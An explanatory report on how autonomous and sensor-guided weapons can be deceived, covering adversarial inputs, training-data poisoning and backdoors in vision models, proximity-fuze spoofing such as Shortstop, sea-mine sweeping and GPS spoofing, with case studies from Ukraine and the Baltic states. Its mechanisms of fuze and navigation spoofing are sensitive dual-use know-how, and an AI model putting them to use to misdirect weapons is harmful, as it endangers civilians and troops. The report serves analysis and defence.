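# Spoofing attacks on autonomous weapons: early detonation, fire on civilians and the safeguards needed

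## What is spoofing, and which weapons are exposed to it?

Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver false information that it treats as real. Examples include a counterfeit satellite signal that puts a ship's computed position on dry land and a false echo on a radar screen. Armies have long deceived each other's instruments. The newer problem is that some weapons go from sensor reading to explosion without a person involved who could notice that the reading makes no sense.

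An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses almost the same definition. In the ICRC's account, which Outlook India summarises in *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the result with a preset target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, as Hindustan Times explains in *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

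In this report, the deployer is the side that activates the weapon, and the adversary is the side that manipulates what the weapon senses or has learned. The adversary can change what the weapon attacks, without touching its controls, by making the wrong thing fit its target profile.

### From sensor reading to explosion

The Swedish startup Scaleout Systems writes software for such weapons. Its *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes an engagement in which a drone searched a snow-covered test range at −18 °C for three kinds of military vehicle, then pursued its target with no operator in the loop.

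The weapon's camera feeds a small neural network that, about 30 times a second, draws a box around each object it recognises and attaches a label and a confidence score. False information can enter through the scene, since the camera records whatever is in front of it. It can also have entered long before the flight, through the pictures on which the developers trained the network.

Next, the software converts a box in an image into a location on the ground. It stores the real dimensions of each vehicle type and can use them to estimate distance. An object of real height H that spans h pixels, seen through a lens with a focal length of f pixels, is about f × H / h away. The label determines H, so a wrong label also produces a wrong distance. The calculation also uses the drone's own position, so a false satellite signal that shifts this position also shifts the target's computed location.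 Scaleout advertises flight without GPS but lists GPS drift among its sources of error.

A single estimate was off by 0.5% to 5%. The software averages successive estimates, giving more weight to those with higher confidence, which reduced the error to one or two metres in field tests. Averaging reduces the errors from ordinary camera jitter because they scatter in all directions, but it would not remove the error from a deception that looks the same in every frame.

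The next step is the firing rule, here a weighted score that ranks every detected object and passes the highest on for pursuit. The rule relies on the objects' labels and has no independent way to check them. The drone steers toward the top-ranked object, flies to its last known position if it drops out of sight, and corrects its course 30 to 50 times a second once the camera finds it again. In an armed munition, the last step is the fuze, the device that triggers the explosion. Many fuzes have their own sensor, which an adversary can attack separately from the camera and the ranking.

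Scaleout reports that heavy fog and low contrast challenged its detection models. It reports no trial against anyone who was trying to fool them.

### Jamming, spoofing and their relatives

Jamming drowns out a signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable. The Russian and Ukrainian armies jam radio so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times. A jammed receiver can detect that it has lost the signal, and designers can give the weapon a backup. A spoofed receiver still produces a result, but the result is wrong. If a false satellite signal makes a drone compute that it is ten kilometres east of its real position, the drone changes course to correct an error that doesn't exist and flies the wrong way.

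A decoy is a false object, such as an inflatable tank, that would also fool a human observer at the same distance. An adversarial input is an object, pattern or signal designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, and it may look like nothing in particular to a person. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik (2024), opens with the best-known case. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed an object that anyone would recognise as a turtle. Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with around 90% certainty, and kept doing so when they rotated it and turned it over.

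Such inputs work because a model learns patterns in data, and the patterns that usually lead it to the right answer may differ from the ones a person would use. A model may stay accurate in a snowstorm yet fail because of a bumper sticker. Kwik stresses that the adversary needs access only to the weapon's surroundings, not to the weapon itself. That is true of placing the pattern but not necessarily of finding one, since a definition that Kwik quotes has the attacker first learning which input will lead the system to a given output. The turtle was made in a laboratory, and the image classifier it fooled was not connected to a weapon.

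Poisoning happens earlier, when an adversary tampers with training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Kwik gives the example of a spam filter, which attackers gradually teach to let real spam through by sending it carefully crafted messages. Military developers are exposed to this because pictures of infantry fighting vehicles are much scarcer than pictures of dogs, which tempts them to take data, labels or half-finished models from outside sources. Kwik notes that even the Pentagon has used gig-economy workers to label images for drones.

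A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. In one experiment, researchers tampered with a model that reads handwritten digits so that it answered "8" to any digit with a single pixel added in the bottom right corner. Without the pixel, it worked normally. Backdoors are hard to find by testing because the testers would have to hit on the trigger. Because a whole fleet is likely to run the same model, one trigger could affect every unit.

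Finally, hijacking is outright seizure of control. For example, an intruder could break into a drone's command link and fly it at a target they choose, and the drone's sensors may still be working perfectly. The other methods leave the weapon running its deployer's software.

### What an adversary may want

When a weapon misidentifies something, the error is either a false positive, where it treats something that is not a valid target as one, or a false negative, where it fails to recognise a valid target. Kwik uses this distinction to list the aims of spoofing, which is useful because some aims are much harder to achieve than others.

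An adversary may want the weapon to fire on the deployer's own forces or on civilians. In the first case, the adversary could poison the weapon so that it labels the deployer's tanks as enemy tanks. For the second, Kwik imagines a perimeter gun that shoots villagers because their bags carry an adversarial pattern. Shooting civilians helps the adversary militarily because it turns the local population against the deployer, who may have to withdraw a whole fleet of otherwise working weapons.

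Often the adversary will not care what gets hit. If a swarm of drones wastes its munitions on barrels and trees while an armoured column advances, the deception succeeds, and it succeeds equally well if the drones also hit a bus. Kwik compares this to British deception in the Second World War, when false intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably did not want English homes destroyed, but they wanted the bombs to fall away from the real targets.

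Some spoofing attacks aim for a false negative, where the weapon fails to recognise a real target. Soldiers might wear a fabric patch that stops the weapon from classing them as soldiers. The adversary usually cannot see what the model labels them as instead, which could be "civilian", "Red Cross staff" or nothing at all. A more elaborate version works on weapons that hold fire when too many civilians are near the target. The adversary makes the model detect a crowd of civilians that is not there, so the weapon aborts its attack.

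The least demanding aim of spoofing is a general loss of accuracy, which Kwik calls random drop, because any error is enough. Smoke already has this effect on laser-guided bombs, which may then land in a field or in a populated area. With an autonomous weapon, the attacker's main aim may be to make the deployer lose faith in it and switch it off.

Making a weapon miss is easier than making it hit a particular wrong target, such as a group of civilians. This complicates Kwik's remark that adversarial methods could let "a tech team with a printer" hold off a technological superpower. A printer may be enough to spoil a weapon's aim, but it is much less clear that it is enough to direct the weapon at a market. Kwik also assumes that the adversary seeks a military advantage, and expressly excludes terrorists. A group that wants civilian deaths for their own sake would need to direct the weapon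 at civilians, although it might also settle for random errors in a crowded place. The adversary's goal also affects whether the deployer or the adversary legally counts as the attacker.

### Four kinds of weapon

An adversary's options depend first on what the weapon senses. Some of the weapons below are not autonomous, but all act on a reading that someone might falsify.

| Weapon | What it senses | What the reading settles | What a false reading could cause |
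|---|---|---|---|
| Munition with a proximity fuze | Nearness of the target or the ground, often from a reflected radio signal | When to explode | An explosion at the wrong moment |
| Drone guided by satellite navigation | Signals from satellites | Where the drone is, and so which way to fly | Arrival at the wrong place |
| Loitering munition that recognises targets | Camera images or radar emissions | Which object to dive on | An attack on the wrong object, or no attack |
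| Automated gun | Radar tracks, often with camera images | What counts as a target, and where to aim | Fire at the wrong thing, or no fire |

A proximity fuze has the narrowest task, which is to detonate when it is close to a target. It has no model of what a target looks like, so patterned stickers and poisoned training data don't affect it, but spoofing could make it detonate too early. A drone that flies to coordinates by satellite navigation doesn't recognize targets either. It is not an autonomous weapon under the definition above, because a person chose the coordinates, but a false position can still send its warhead somewhere nobody chose. This possibility comes up again with the drones that have strayed into the Baltic states.

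Loitering munitions are flying bombs that wait over an area until they find or are given a target, then dive on it. Some home on radar emissions of a particular kind, and the Israeli Harpy is the standard example. Others use cameras. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two Russian types, which are exposed to spoofing in quite different ways.

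The Molniya is a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. In the mass-produced version, an operator locks it onto a target, and the software then follows a patch of contrast and motion to the end, even if the radio link drops. The software does not classify objects, so an attacker cannot trick it into mislabeling one, and a person has at least looked at the target. The V2U searches for and selects targets itself. Its camera feeds an image-recognition network on a small Nvidia computer, and it navigates without satellite signals, using a laser altimeter and stored terrain profiles. Recent examples have no modem, so there is no control signal to jam. Russia has in effect traded exposure to jamming for another exposure, because the drone now depends almost entirely on what its camera records and what its network has learned.

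CSIS cites a reported case from May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign of autonomous target selection. But an operator may have been involved in the attack, since V2Us from June and July 2025 still contained modems for the mobile phone network. Only examples from October and November had no modem.

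Automated guns are mainly built to shoot down drones. At a demonstration on the island of Gotland, the manufacturer Saab linked a radar that detects, tracks and classifies objects to a command system and a remotely operated gun. The defence publisher Janes describes a related Swedish system, Loke, which combines the same type of radar with heavy machine guns and electronic warfare equipment. Neither Saab nor Janes reports that the gun fires without a human decision. But there are few steps between the radar track and the trigger, and a false track would reach the operator as a target the radar had already classified.

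### Autonomy in use in 2026

In most machine targeting in Ukraine, an operator still picks the target, and software keeps the weapon locked on for the last seconds after jamming cuts the link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. According to Hindustan Times, Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

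Software appears to have chosen the target in a Russian drone strike on 6 July 2026, according to a New York Times investigation of 24 August, as retold by Hindustan Times. Operators launched about six drones toward a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front, without designating a target there. As one drone approached, its software most likely selected the propane tanks. But the drone missed the tanks and hit an apartment building, where the blast fatally injured three people who had taken shelter: Oleksiy Svirin, 41, Roman Karpiy, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting.

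The evidence that the drones were autonomous comes from their wreckage. They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. Inside two of them, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a hobbyist's minicomputer that sells from $249. It was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that set out what the drone should attack. This is good evidence about the type of drone but a little weaker for the fatal one, because the New York Times shows the wreckage of two other drones, as Meduza (2026) points out in *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone*. Russia has not acknowledged the incident, as Yildirim (2026) notes in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Reuters could not independently verify the reports, according to the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax in *ООН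 закликала заборонити автономну зброю після повідомлень про російські ШІ-дрони в Україні*.

Nobody has reported any manipulation at Zaporizhzhia, and the drone seems to have missed on its own. Autonomous weapons can kill the wrong people without any interference from an adversary, and to someone on the street, a spoofed weapon may look identical to one that made its own mistake. Investigators relied on the drone's computer, which survived and could be read. They would need at least that much evidence to show that someone had deceived the drone.

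Ukraine has tested such weapons too. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the armed forces were trying out drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays an earlier report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, but treats it as unconfirmed.

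The other event of 2026 took place on a test range. In January the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors flew a low-cost loitering munition in Sweden with Scaleout's software on board. As Tom's Hardware reports in *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano to independently pick*, the drone detected and located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. It searched for about 200 seconds and finished in under 320, with no need for communication. (Tom's Hardware treats the flight in Scaleout's February article as a separate demonstration.)

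The drone chose its own target only in a limited sense. People had set the mission's parameters with an armoured engineering vehicle in mind, and the drone worked from a map that people had drawn, as Amir (2026) stresses in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. A pilot was also ready to take over. Nobody could have taken over the drones at Zaporizhzhia, because they had no antenna to receive orders.

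## Can a bomb be made to explode before it reaches its target?

A bomb can be made to explode early if its fuze senses the target from a distance. During the Second World War, American engineers set off artillery shells this way in secret tests, and minesweepers set off sea mines by imitating ships. None of those weapons used AI, and there is no public record of anyone deceiving the fuze of an AI-guided munition. But such a munition still needs a fuze, and the older cases show when a false reading can set one off.

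### How a fuze infers distance

An ideal fuze detonates the explosive at the point where it does the most damage. A contact fuze fires when the shell hits something, and a time fuze fires a set number of seconds after the shot. Neither worked well against the fast aircraft of the Second World War, according to *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, the US Naval Historical Center's compilation of wartime documents. Gunners seldom hit an aircraft directly, and a slight error in setting the time put the explosion too far away to do damage.

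A proximity fuze, which needs only to come near its target, is usually a very small radio set. It transmits a signal, and an aircraft or the ground reflects part of that signal back. The reflection gets stronger as the distance shrinks, and once it reaches a set strength, the fuze fires. This also suits attacks on troops. A shell that bursts in the air covers a wider area than one that explodes on the surface, where much of the energy goes into digging a crater, as NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes* explains. (NIST is the American measurement institute, and its predecessor developed such fuzes for bombs and rockets.)

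The fuze estimates distance from the strength of the signal it receives. This works as long as it receives only reflections of its own signal. If another transmitter sends a signal that resembles a strong reflection, the fuze fires in mid-air even though nothing in it is broken.

A fuze can produce a false reading without an adversary's interference. When the Navy began testing complete fuzes at its Dahlgren proving ground in September 1941, many shells burst too soon. The developers concluded that part of a vacuum tube inside the fuze was probably vibrating, causing a disturbance that the circuit registered as a target. By January 1942, slightly more than half of the fuzes in a test worked, which the developers considered good enough to bring in a manufacturer.

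The first deliberate deception of the fuze took place in an American test. Vannevar Bush and Alfred Loomis, two leaders of American military research, had asked Winfield Salisbury of Harvard's wartime radio laboratory to find out whether an enemy could defeat the new fuze. Merle Tuve, the physicist in charge of developing it, was telling the military that nobody could interfere with it. In *Proximity Fuze Jamming*, Salisbury recalls that Tuve's team fired shells almost straight up in North Carolina, with a puff of smoke in place of the explosive. Normally the smoke appeared 30 to 40 feet above the ground as the shells came back down. With Salisbury's transmitter running, it appeared at about 4,000 feet.

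Tuve blamed a bad batch of fuzes. Salisbury switched the transmitter off, and the next shells burst at about 30 feet again. Tuve still would not concede that the transmitter had caused the early bursts, even though he knew the fuze better than anyone and knew that Salisbury was standing beside him with one. A soldier in battle who sees a shell burst early has much less reason to suspect deception.

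Salisbury called his device a jammer, but it was a spoofer, since the fuzes received a usable signal and detonated in response. The story rests mainly on his memoir. WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo* also reports that Bush commissioned the work without Tuve's knowledge, though it may draw on the same recollections. According to Salisbury, the military rushed to build 200 of his transmitters after German troops captured 20,000 of the shells in the Battle of the Bulge. The Germans never used the shells, because their engineers had told them that such a fuze could not survive being fired from a gun.

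According to NIST's history, designers worked after the war to protect fuzes from interference, partly by disguising their signals, so a trick that worked on a 1940s fuze may not work on later ones.

### Shortstop

The clearest precedent for defending troops this way is Shortstop, an American system that picks up the signal from an incoming shell's proximity fuze and returns a false one, making the shell explode early. US Army forces preparing for the 1991 Gulf War asked for something to counter Iraqi artillery, and the Whittaker Corporation of California built Shortstop, but the war ended before anyone could deploy it.

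The Army then tested Shortstop at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Unnamed "test officials" reported that none of more than 5,000 live artillery and mortar rounds, fired singly and in barrages, reached its intended target. This account comes from an undated page of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that collects information on weapons. The page describes the system as 100% effective "against selected weapons".

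The Los Angeles Times' *Troops in Bosnia Using Firm's Defense Umbrella*, from February 1996, attributes the same figure to James Schultz, Whittaker's director of business development, who hoped to sell the Army and its allies several thousand units. Schultz spoke of "a variety of enemy weapons" instead of selected ones.

These accounts don't list the weapons or identify who selected them, so a reader can't tell whether the testers left out fuzes that Shortstop failed to trigger. A shell with a contact or time fuze would be unaffected because it doesn't rely on a reflected signal. A fuze with a well-disguised signal might be unaffected too. The accounts also don't give the distance at which the shells burst or where the fragments landed. If the officials reported the Yuma result correctly, it shows that a defender facing vulnerable fuzes can repeatedly set them off early, even in a barrage.

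There is less evidence from the field. The Los Angeles Times reported that about three dozen units were in Bosnia by early 1996, but the project engineer it quoted could say only that he expected the system to work if troops needed it. Bellamy (1996), in *GIs to get missile interceptors*, pointed out that the warring factions in Bosnia had nothing like American technology. If they had few proximity fuzes, Shortstop had little to deceive. The Army returned the prototypes to its stocks in 1997.

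The only figure for the 2003 invasion of Iraq comes from StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2003), which reports that Shortstop detonates only about half of enemy proximity fuzes early. It also reports that the system was popular because soldiers could see shells bursting too soon over other units. This is weak evidence, since StrategyPage names no source and gives no count of shells. Still, a drop from all to half is plausible when the enemy chooses the ammunition.

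Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Shortstop EW system deployed in Bosnia* reports that Whittaker also said Shortstop could cut casualties among ground troops by up to 50%. The Federation of American Scientists gives the same figure without naming the company, but only for the first stages of an attack. The Army thought the system was worth having. One of its commanders asked for twelve units in February 1998, and Condor Systems won a contract for 40 more in August 1999.

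### Sea mines and the ships that imitated ships

Shortstop had to spoof a shell for only a few seconds, while minesweepers had to spoof mines that could lie on the seabed for months. Minesweepers and mine designers kept adapting to each other, so the history of minesweeping shows what happens after the first successful spoof.

An influence mine explodes when it senses a ship nearby, for example from the ship's magnetic field or noise. It is closer to an autonomous weapon than any artillery shell is, because nobody decides which ship it will sink once a crew has laid it. *America's Use of Sea Mines* (Duncan, 1962), a history by a physicist at the US Naval Ordnance Laboratory, describes designers as building "intelligence" into their mines.

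In October 1939 the steamer Marwari hit a mine off Swansea, in a channel that the Royal Navy had swept many times. The sweepers had been dragging cables to cut the moorings of floating mines, but this one was magnetic. By November Britain was losing four or five merchant ships a day, according to *Minesweeping in the Second World War* (Stanley, 2020). On 23 November, watchers saw German aircraft drop mines that came to rest on mudflats at Shoeburyness. A naval team made two of them safe the next day, which let the Admiralty's scientists study intact mines and work out what would set them off.

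Their answer was to produce a magnetic field like a ship's, but at a distance from any real ship. Tugs and trawlers towed electric cables, and Wellington bombers flew low over the water with a huge coil. The mines went off, and Germany changed the mines. Stanley's account gives the sequence:

| When | Change in German mines | Consequence for British sweepers |
|---|---|---|
| May 1940 | Some magnetic mines responded to the opposite polarity | A second sweep of the same water, which doubled the work |
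| August 1940 | Mines stayed dormant for a time, or let a number of ships pass before exploding | Repeated sweeps, because a clear channel might not be clear |
| October 1940 | Acoustic mines responded to a ship's noise | A vibrating hammer that imitated the noise, once a team had recovered a mine |
| 1941 | Mines combined magnetic and acoustic sensors | Ships in unswept water at risk even with their magnetic fields neutralised |
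| Summer 1944 | Mines sensed the change in water pressure under a moving ship | No effective sweep, and a slower build-up in Normandy |

Ship counters made mines harder to sweep. A mine with a counter exploded only after a set number of ships had passed over it, and each pass by a sweeper counted as one ship. In Swansea Bay, one British vessel went over the same water for four days before six mines exploded on a single lap.

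American designers took a related approach with magnetic mines that, Duncan writes, fired only after two or three changes in the field, one the reverse of another, with the right interval between them. A sweeper that got the timing wrong exploded no mines, or exploded a few and left those with different settings live. The mines that were hardest to spoof responded to a combination of pressure and magnetic changes. Waves could imitate the pressure change and a towed cable could imitate the magnetic one, but during the war nobody found a satisfactory way to produce the pressure change without moving a ship. The United States and Germany held this type back until late in the war. The Americans feared that an enemy would learn how it worked and use it against them, and Duncan thinks the Germans probably had similar reasons.

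The Naval Ordnance Laboratory built an acoustic mine that responded to sounds existing noisemakers did not produce, and considered it unsweepable. But the rumble of distant explosions could set it off, and the Japanese eventually learned to sweep it, although they often had no sweepers in the right place.

Navies also used the opposite deception and made real ships harder to sense. American yards fitted nearly 13,000 ships with electric coils that cancelled most of the hull's magnetic field, at a cost of about $300 million. A mine that failed to detect such a ship produced a false negative. Duncan mentions a captain who switched off the current after bringing his ship into port and immediately lost the ship to a mine.

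Setting off a weapon early is also dangerous for whoever does it. In January 1940, the first mine that the Royal Navy's magnet ship Borde detonated exploded 40 yards from its hull and damaged the ship. That December, the trawler Courtier set off four acoustic mines in quick succession, and the last explosion broke the legs of four crew members.

Requiring several different signals made mines much harder to deceive, and should do the same for newer munitions. But a munition diving on its target has to act on what it senses in a second or two, whereas a mine can wait, letting five ships pass and sinking the sixth. Both navies also relied heavily on examining captured equipment, which suggests that a fuze becomes easier to deceive once an adversary has one to study.

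### Why a false signal is not always enough

A munition can explode only after its fuze arms, which means removing the safety features that keep the detonator from setting off the main charge. In a typical wartime proximity fuze, one of these was a solid barrier between the detonator and the next explosive in the chain. If the detonator fired with the barrier in place, the shell did not explode.

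Most First World War fuzes relied on a single safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to going off by accident. *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a presentation for weapons engineers, dates the requirement for two independent conditions to the fuzes of the Second World War, and notes that most such rules exist because soldiers and civilians were killed. The American rules are now in the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017). NATO's *AC/310, Sub-Group 2 on Fuzing and Other Initiation Systems of Munitions* lists the alliance's counterpart, STANAG 4187.

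An earlier edition of the American standard, which the website emilspec reproduces, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming on its own. Different physical conditions must release them, and designers should avoid conditions that the munition might meet before launch. At least one feature must depend on something that happens after the launch begins. For a shell, the two conditions might be the violent acceleration in the gun barrel and the rapid spin that follows, because dropping a crate of shells may jolt them but won't spin them.

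What an adversary can achieve with a false signal therefore depends on where the munition is.

Spoofing a bomb's fuze in storage should have no effect. The fuze has not sensed a launch, so its safety features are still in place, and it may not have power. Many wartime fuzes drew power from a small windmill that turned only in the airflow during flight. NIST describes others with a battery that the force of launch activates. A saboteur could still blow up an ammunition store by other means, but that would not be spoofing.

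The munition is not yet armed just after launch. This delay gives it time to reach safe separation, the distance at which an explosion would no longer endanger the people who launched it. A false target signal during the delay should also have no effect if the fuze works as intended.

Once the munition has armed, its fuze will detonate it on detecting a target, so a false signal can cause an explosion. Salisbury's test shells and the rounds at Yuma were all armed. A designer can shorten the exposed part of the flight by arming the munition later, but must arm it at some point.

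A false signal gains a defender little when the munition is already near its target, because the genuine signal is about to arrive and the explosion comes only slightly early. A shell that bursts at 60 metres instead of 10 may spare people in a trench, but it can still kill someone standing in the open.

Safety standards thus protect the deployer from accidents much better than they protect anyone from deception. The hazard analysis in the edition that emilspec reproduces covers what could go wrong "in the phases before safe separation", but an adversary would strike after that. The standards also help only if the manufacturer follows them, and a workshop fitting explosives to cheap drones may not.

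The *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a set of slides for munition designers, presents a proposed design in which the guidance computer confirms to the fuze that the munition has accelerated. The slides treat this as invalid, partly because the fuze doesn't sense the acceleration itself. This principle is useful for AI-guided munitions, because if the software that steers the weapon could also confirm its launch, one corrupted computer could remove a safety feature that is supposed to be independent of it. The US Defense Department's Defense Standardization Program now also lists separate safety criteria for remotely controlled fuzes. A false command is a possible threat to those fuzes, although that would be hijacking, not spoofing.

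### Who is underneath

Detonating a munition early usually protects the people at the target, but whether it harms anyone else depends on what is below the munition when it explodes.

Harmless early detonations have been documented both in tests and in war. Salisbury's shells released their smoke far above an empty range. Sweepers exploded many mines at a safe distance from any ship. StrategyPage describes Shortstop causing nearly all of a shell's fragments to fall harmlessly to the ground, which assumes that the ground is empty.

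The same technique could plausibly make a shell explode over bystanders. Bellamy reports that Shortstop could trick a shell into exploding as much as 800 metres from its target. In a town, a shell that explodes 800 metres short of a barracks may be over a school. The danger depends greatly on height, since fragments from a burst at 4,000 feet are spread far more thinly than those from a burst at rooftop level. None of the accounts of Shortstop records a bystander's death, but none describes a search for one either. An adversary who wanted to kill bystanders would also have to control where the shell exploded, which is considerably harder than making it explode early.

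A false signal could detonate a munition among the deployer's own troops only if it arrived after the munition had armed but while it was still above friendly positions. That is possible in principle, since artillery often fires over its own infantry, but there is no documented case of an adversary causing it by deceiving a fuze. Weapons that fire on whatever they sense have killed their own side without any deception. Stanley recounts that in July 1942 the British minesweeper Niger, lost in fog, led the merchant ships it was escorting into a British minefield off Iceland, where the mines could not distinguish British hulls from German ones.

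All three outcomes remain conjecture for AI-guided munitions, and their plausibility depends on the fuze. If the munition carries an ordinary radio proximity fuze, the older evidence applies almost directly, because a better camera does not protect the fuze's radio. A munition that explodes only on contact uses no reflected signal that an adversary could fake, so the adversary would have to make it hit something else first.

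In a third design, which would be new, the software that recognises targets would also decide when to detonate. It would use the camera-based distance estimate described earlier, which depends on how the software labels the target. If it mistook a vehicle 3 metres high for a type 1.5 metres high, it would compute half the true distance, and a warhead set to explode 10 metres from the target would explode at 20. Scaleout uses its estimate to locate targets, not to detonate warheads, and nobody has publicly demonstrated this attack. A separate distance sensor would expose the mismatch, but the designer would still have to choose what the munition does next. If it destroys itself in the air, the fragments again fall on whoever is below.

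## Can false navigation signals send an armed drone to the wrong place?

False navigation signals can send a drone far from its destination. Researchers demonstrated this on an unarmed drone in 2012. Russian interference probably sent off course at least some of the Ukrainian attack drones that came down in the Baltic states in 2026. Ukraine says Russia diverted them on purpose, but there is no public evidence that anyone chose where they would land.

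### How a receiver computes its position

Navigation satellites broadcast precise time signals from about 20,000 km up. A receiver works out its location by comparing how long the signals from several satellites took to arrive, as the Associated Press explains in KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports*. The signals travel at the speed of light, so a timing error of one microsecond produces a distance error of about 300 metres.

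One distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. Three distances would fix its position if it had a perfect clock, but receivers carry cheap clocks, so the clock's error is a fourth unknown and the receiver needs a fourth satellite. For each satellite it has the equation

c × t = d + c × b

where t is the apparent travel time, d the true distance to the satellite, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. Four such equations yield three coordinates and b.

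This calculation doesn't depend on who sent the signals. If counterfeit signals arrive with consistent timings, the receiver solves the same equations and gets a wrong position without any sign of trouble. Open civilian signals are easy to counterfeit in principle because their format has to be public for any manufacturer to build receivers. They are also extremely faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or replace them. Armed forces encrypt their own signals, and some newer civilian signals carry a proof of origin, which a later section covers. In *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, Gaur reports an estimate by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024.

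A drone's autopilot keeps comparing its computed position with the planned route and steers to close any gap, so a false position sends the drone off course. Suppose a drone is flying north and a false signal places it 5 km east of its route. It turns west until its computed position is back on the route, but its true position is now 5 km west of it. The drone then flies on parallel to the route, while its instruments show it on course. To push it further away, the adversary has to keep increasing the error.

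Long-range drones are harder to misdirect with false signals because they don't navigate by satellite alone. They also use inertial navigation, which estimates a drone's position from a known starting point using gyroscopes and other onboard instruments. *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), a BBC analysis republished by the Latvian news site BB.LV, describes drones that rely mainly on these instruments and only occasionally check them against the satellites. If the satellite signal indicates Tver while the instruments indicate Pskov, several hundred kilometres away, the software rejects the signal and navigates without it.

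A spoofer therefore has to keep the false position close to the one the drone's instruments indicate. Jamming requires less care and leaves the drone on inertial navigation, whose errors add up with distance and with every manoeuvre.

### The American drone in Iran, and two tests

The best-known claim that a drone was captured by spoofing dates from December 2011, when Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone. Iranian media had first reported that the army shot it down. Later that month, the Christian Science Monitor published a different account from an unnamed Iranian engineer. The engineer said Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's control link so that it switched to autopilot, then fed it false satellite positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer attributed the damage to the drone's underside to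 a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places.

American officials said the drone had malfunctioned and its operators had lost control of it. Neither side has published data that would settle the matter. The drone's good condition fits a controlled landing better than a crash, although an aircraft of that shape might also have glided down fairly gently. The main problem with the Iranian account is that American military receivers can use encrypted signals, which an adversary cannot simply make up. The account could still be true if the drone switched to open civilian signals when it lost the encrypted ones, but whether the RQ-170 did so is not public.

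Six months later, a team from the University of Texas at Austin under Todd Humphreys showed that part of the Iranian story was feasible. At White Sands in New Mexico, with government permission, the team sent false signals to a small helicopter drone using satellite navigation to hover. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot took over before it hit the ground.

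In 2013, the same group took its equipment aboard a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. The false signals made the yacht appear to drift slightly off course. The crew corrected for the drift, and each correction took the yacht further from its intended route. It ended up hundreds of metres away while the chart on the bridge showed a straight track.

Both tests used civilian receivers, and the researchers knew where the vehicle was and what it was meant to do. The yacht test is in some ways more worrying because a trained crew was watching the instruments and noticed nothing. But neither test involved a fast drone hundreds of kilometres away that used inertial navigation as a check and whose owner was trying to prevent the deception.

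### The Baltic incidents of 2026

In 2026, Ukraine repeatedly attacked Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Russian ports that export oil through the Baltic Sea. The drones flew up to 1,000 km on routes that skirted Latvia and Estonia. A few drones from the war, most of them Russian, had already strayed into the region. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted nine incidents in the Baltic states in all of 2025 and at least 15 between January and late May 2026.

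On 23 March, in the first of the spring crashes, a Ukrainian drone came down near Lake Lavysas in southern Lithuania during an attack on Primorsk. Lithuanian radar had not detected it, according to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis by the Polish think tank OSW. At about 2:30 a.m. on 25 March, a second drone exploded in the Krāslava region of Latvia. Military Times reports that a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia at 3:43 a.m. Nobody was hurt, and the plant kept running. Andrus Merilo, who commanded the Estonian forces, was fairly confident that the drone had carried explosives. More drones crashed in Finland on 29 March and in Estonia on 31 March.

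On 7 May, drones crossed from Russia into Latvia, and at least one exploded at an oil depot in Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. The explosion damaged four empty tanks and left a small patch of ground smouldering. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa told the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, to resign, and he did so on 10 May (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Siliņa lost her majority as a result, and on 14 May she announced that she would resign too. The coalition was already deeply divided over national security, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, so the drone triggered her resignation but was not the only cause.

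On 19 May a Romanian jet shot down a drone that had entered Estonia from Russia, the first time an allied jet had shot down a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The Estonian military said Russia had been spoofing and jamming heavily at the time, according to a Reuters report in Japan Today. The next day, people in Vilnius went into shelters because of another drone near the Belarusian border.

French jets shot down a drone over Latvia in June, according to Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days*. NATO aircraft destroyed another over central Lithuania early on 15 September, and Daily Baltic's *NATO fighters destroy drone over Lithuania as police secure debris area* (2026) reported that its type was still unclear.

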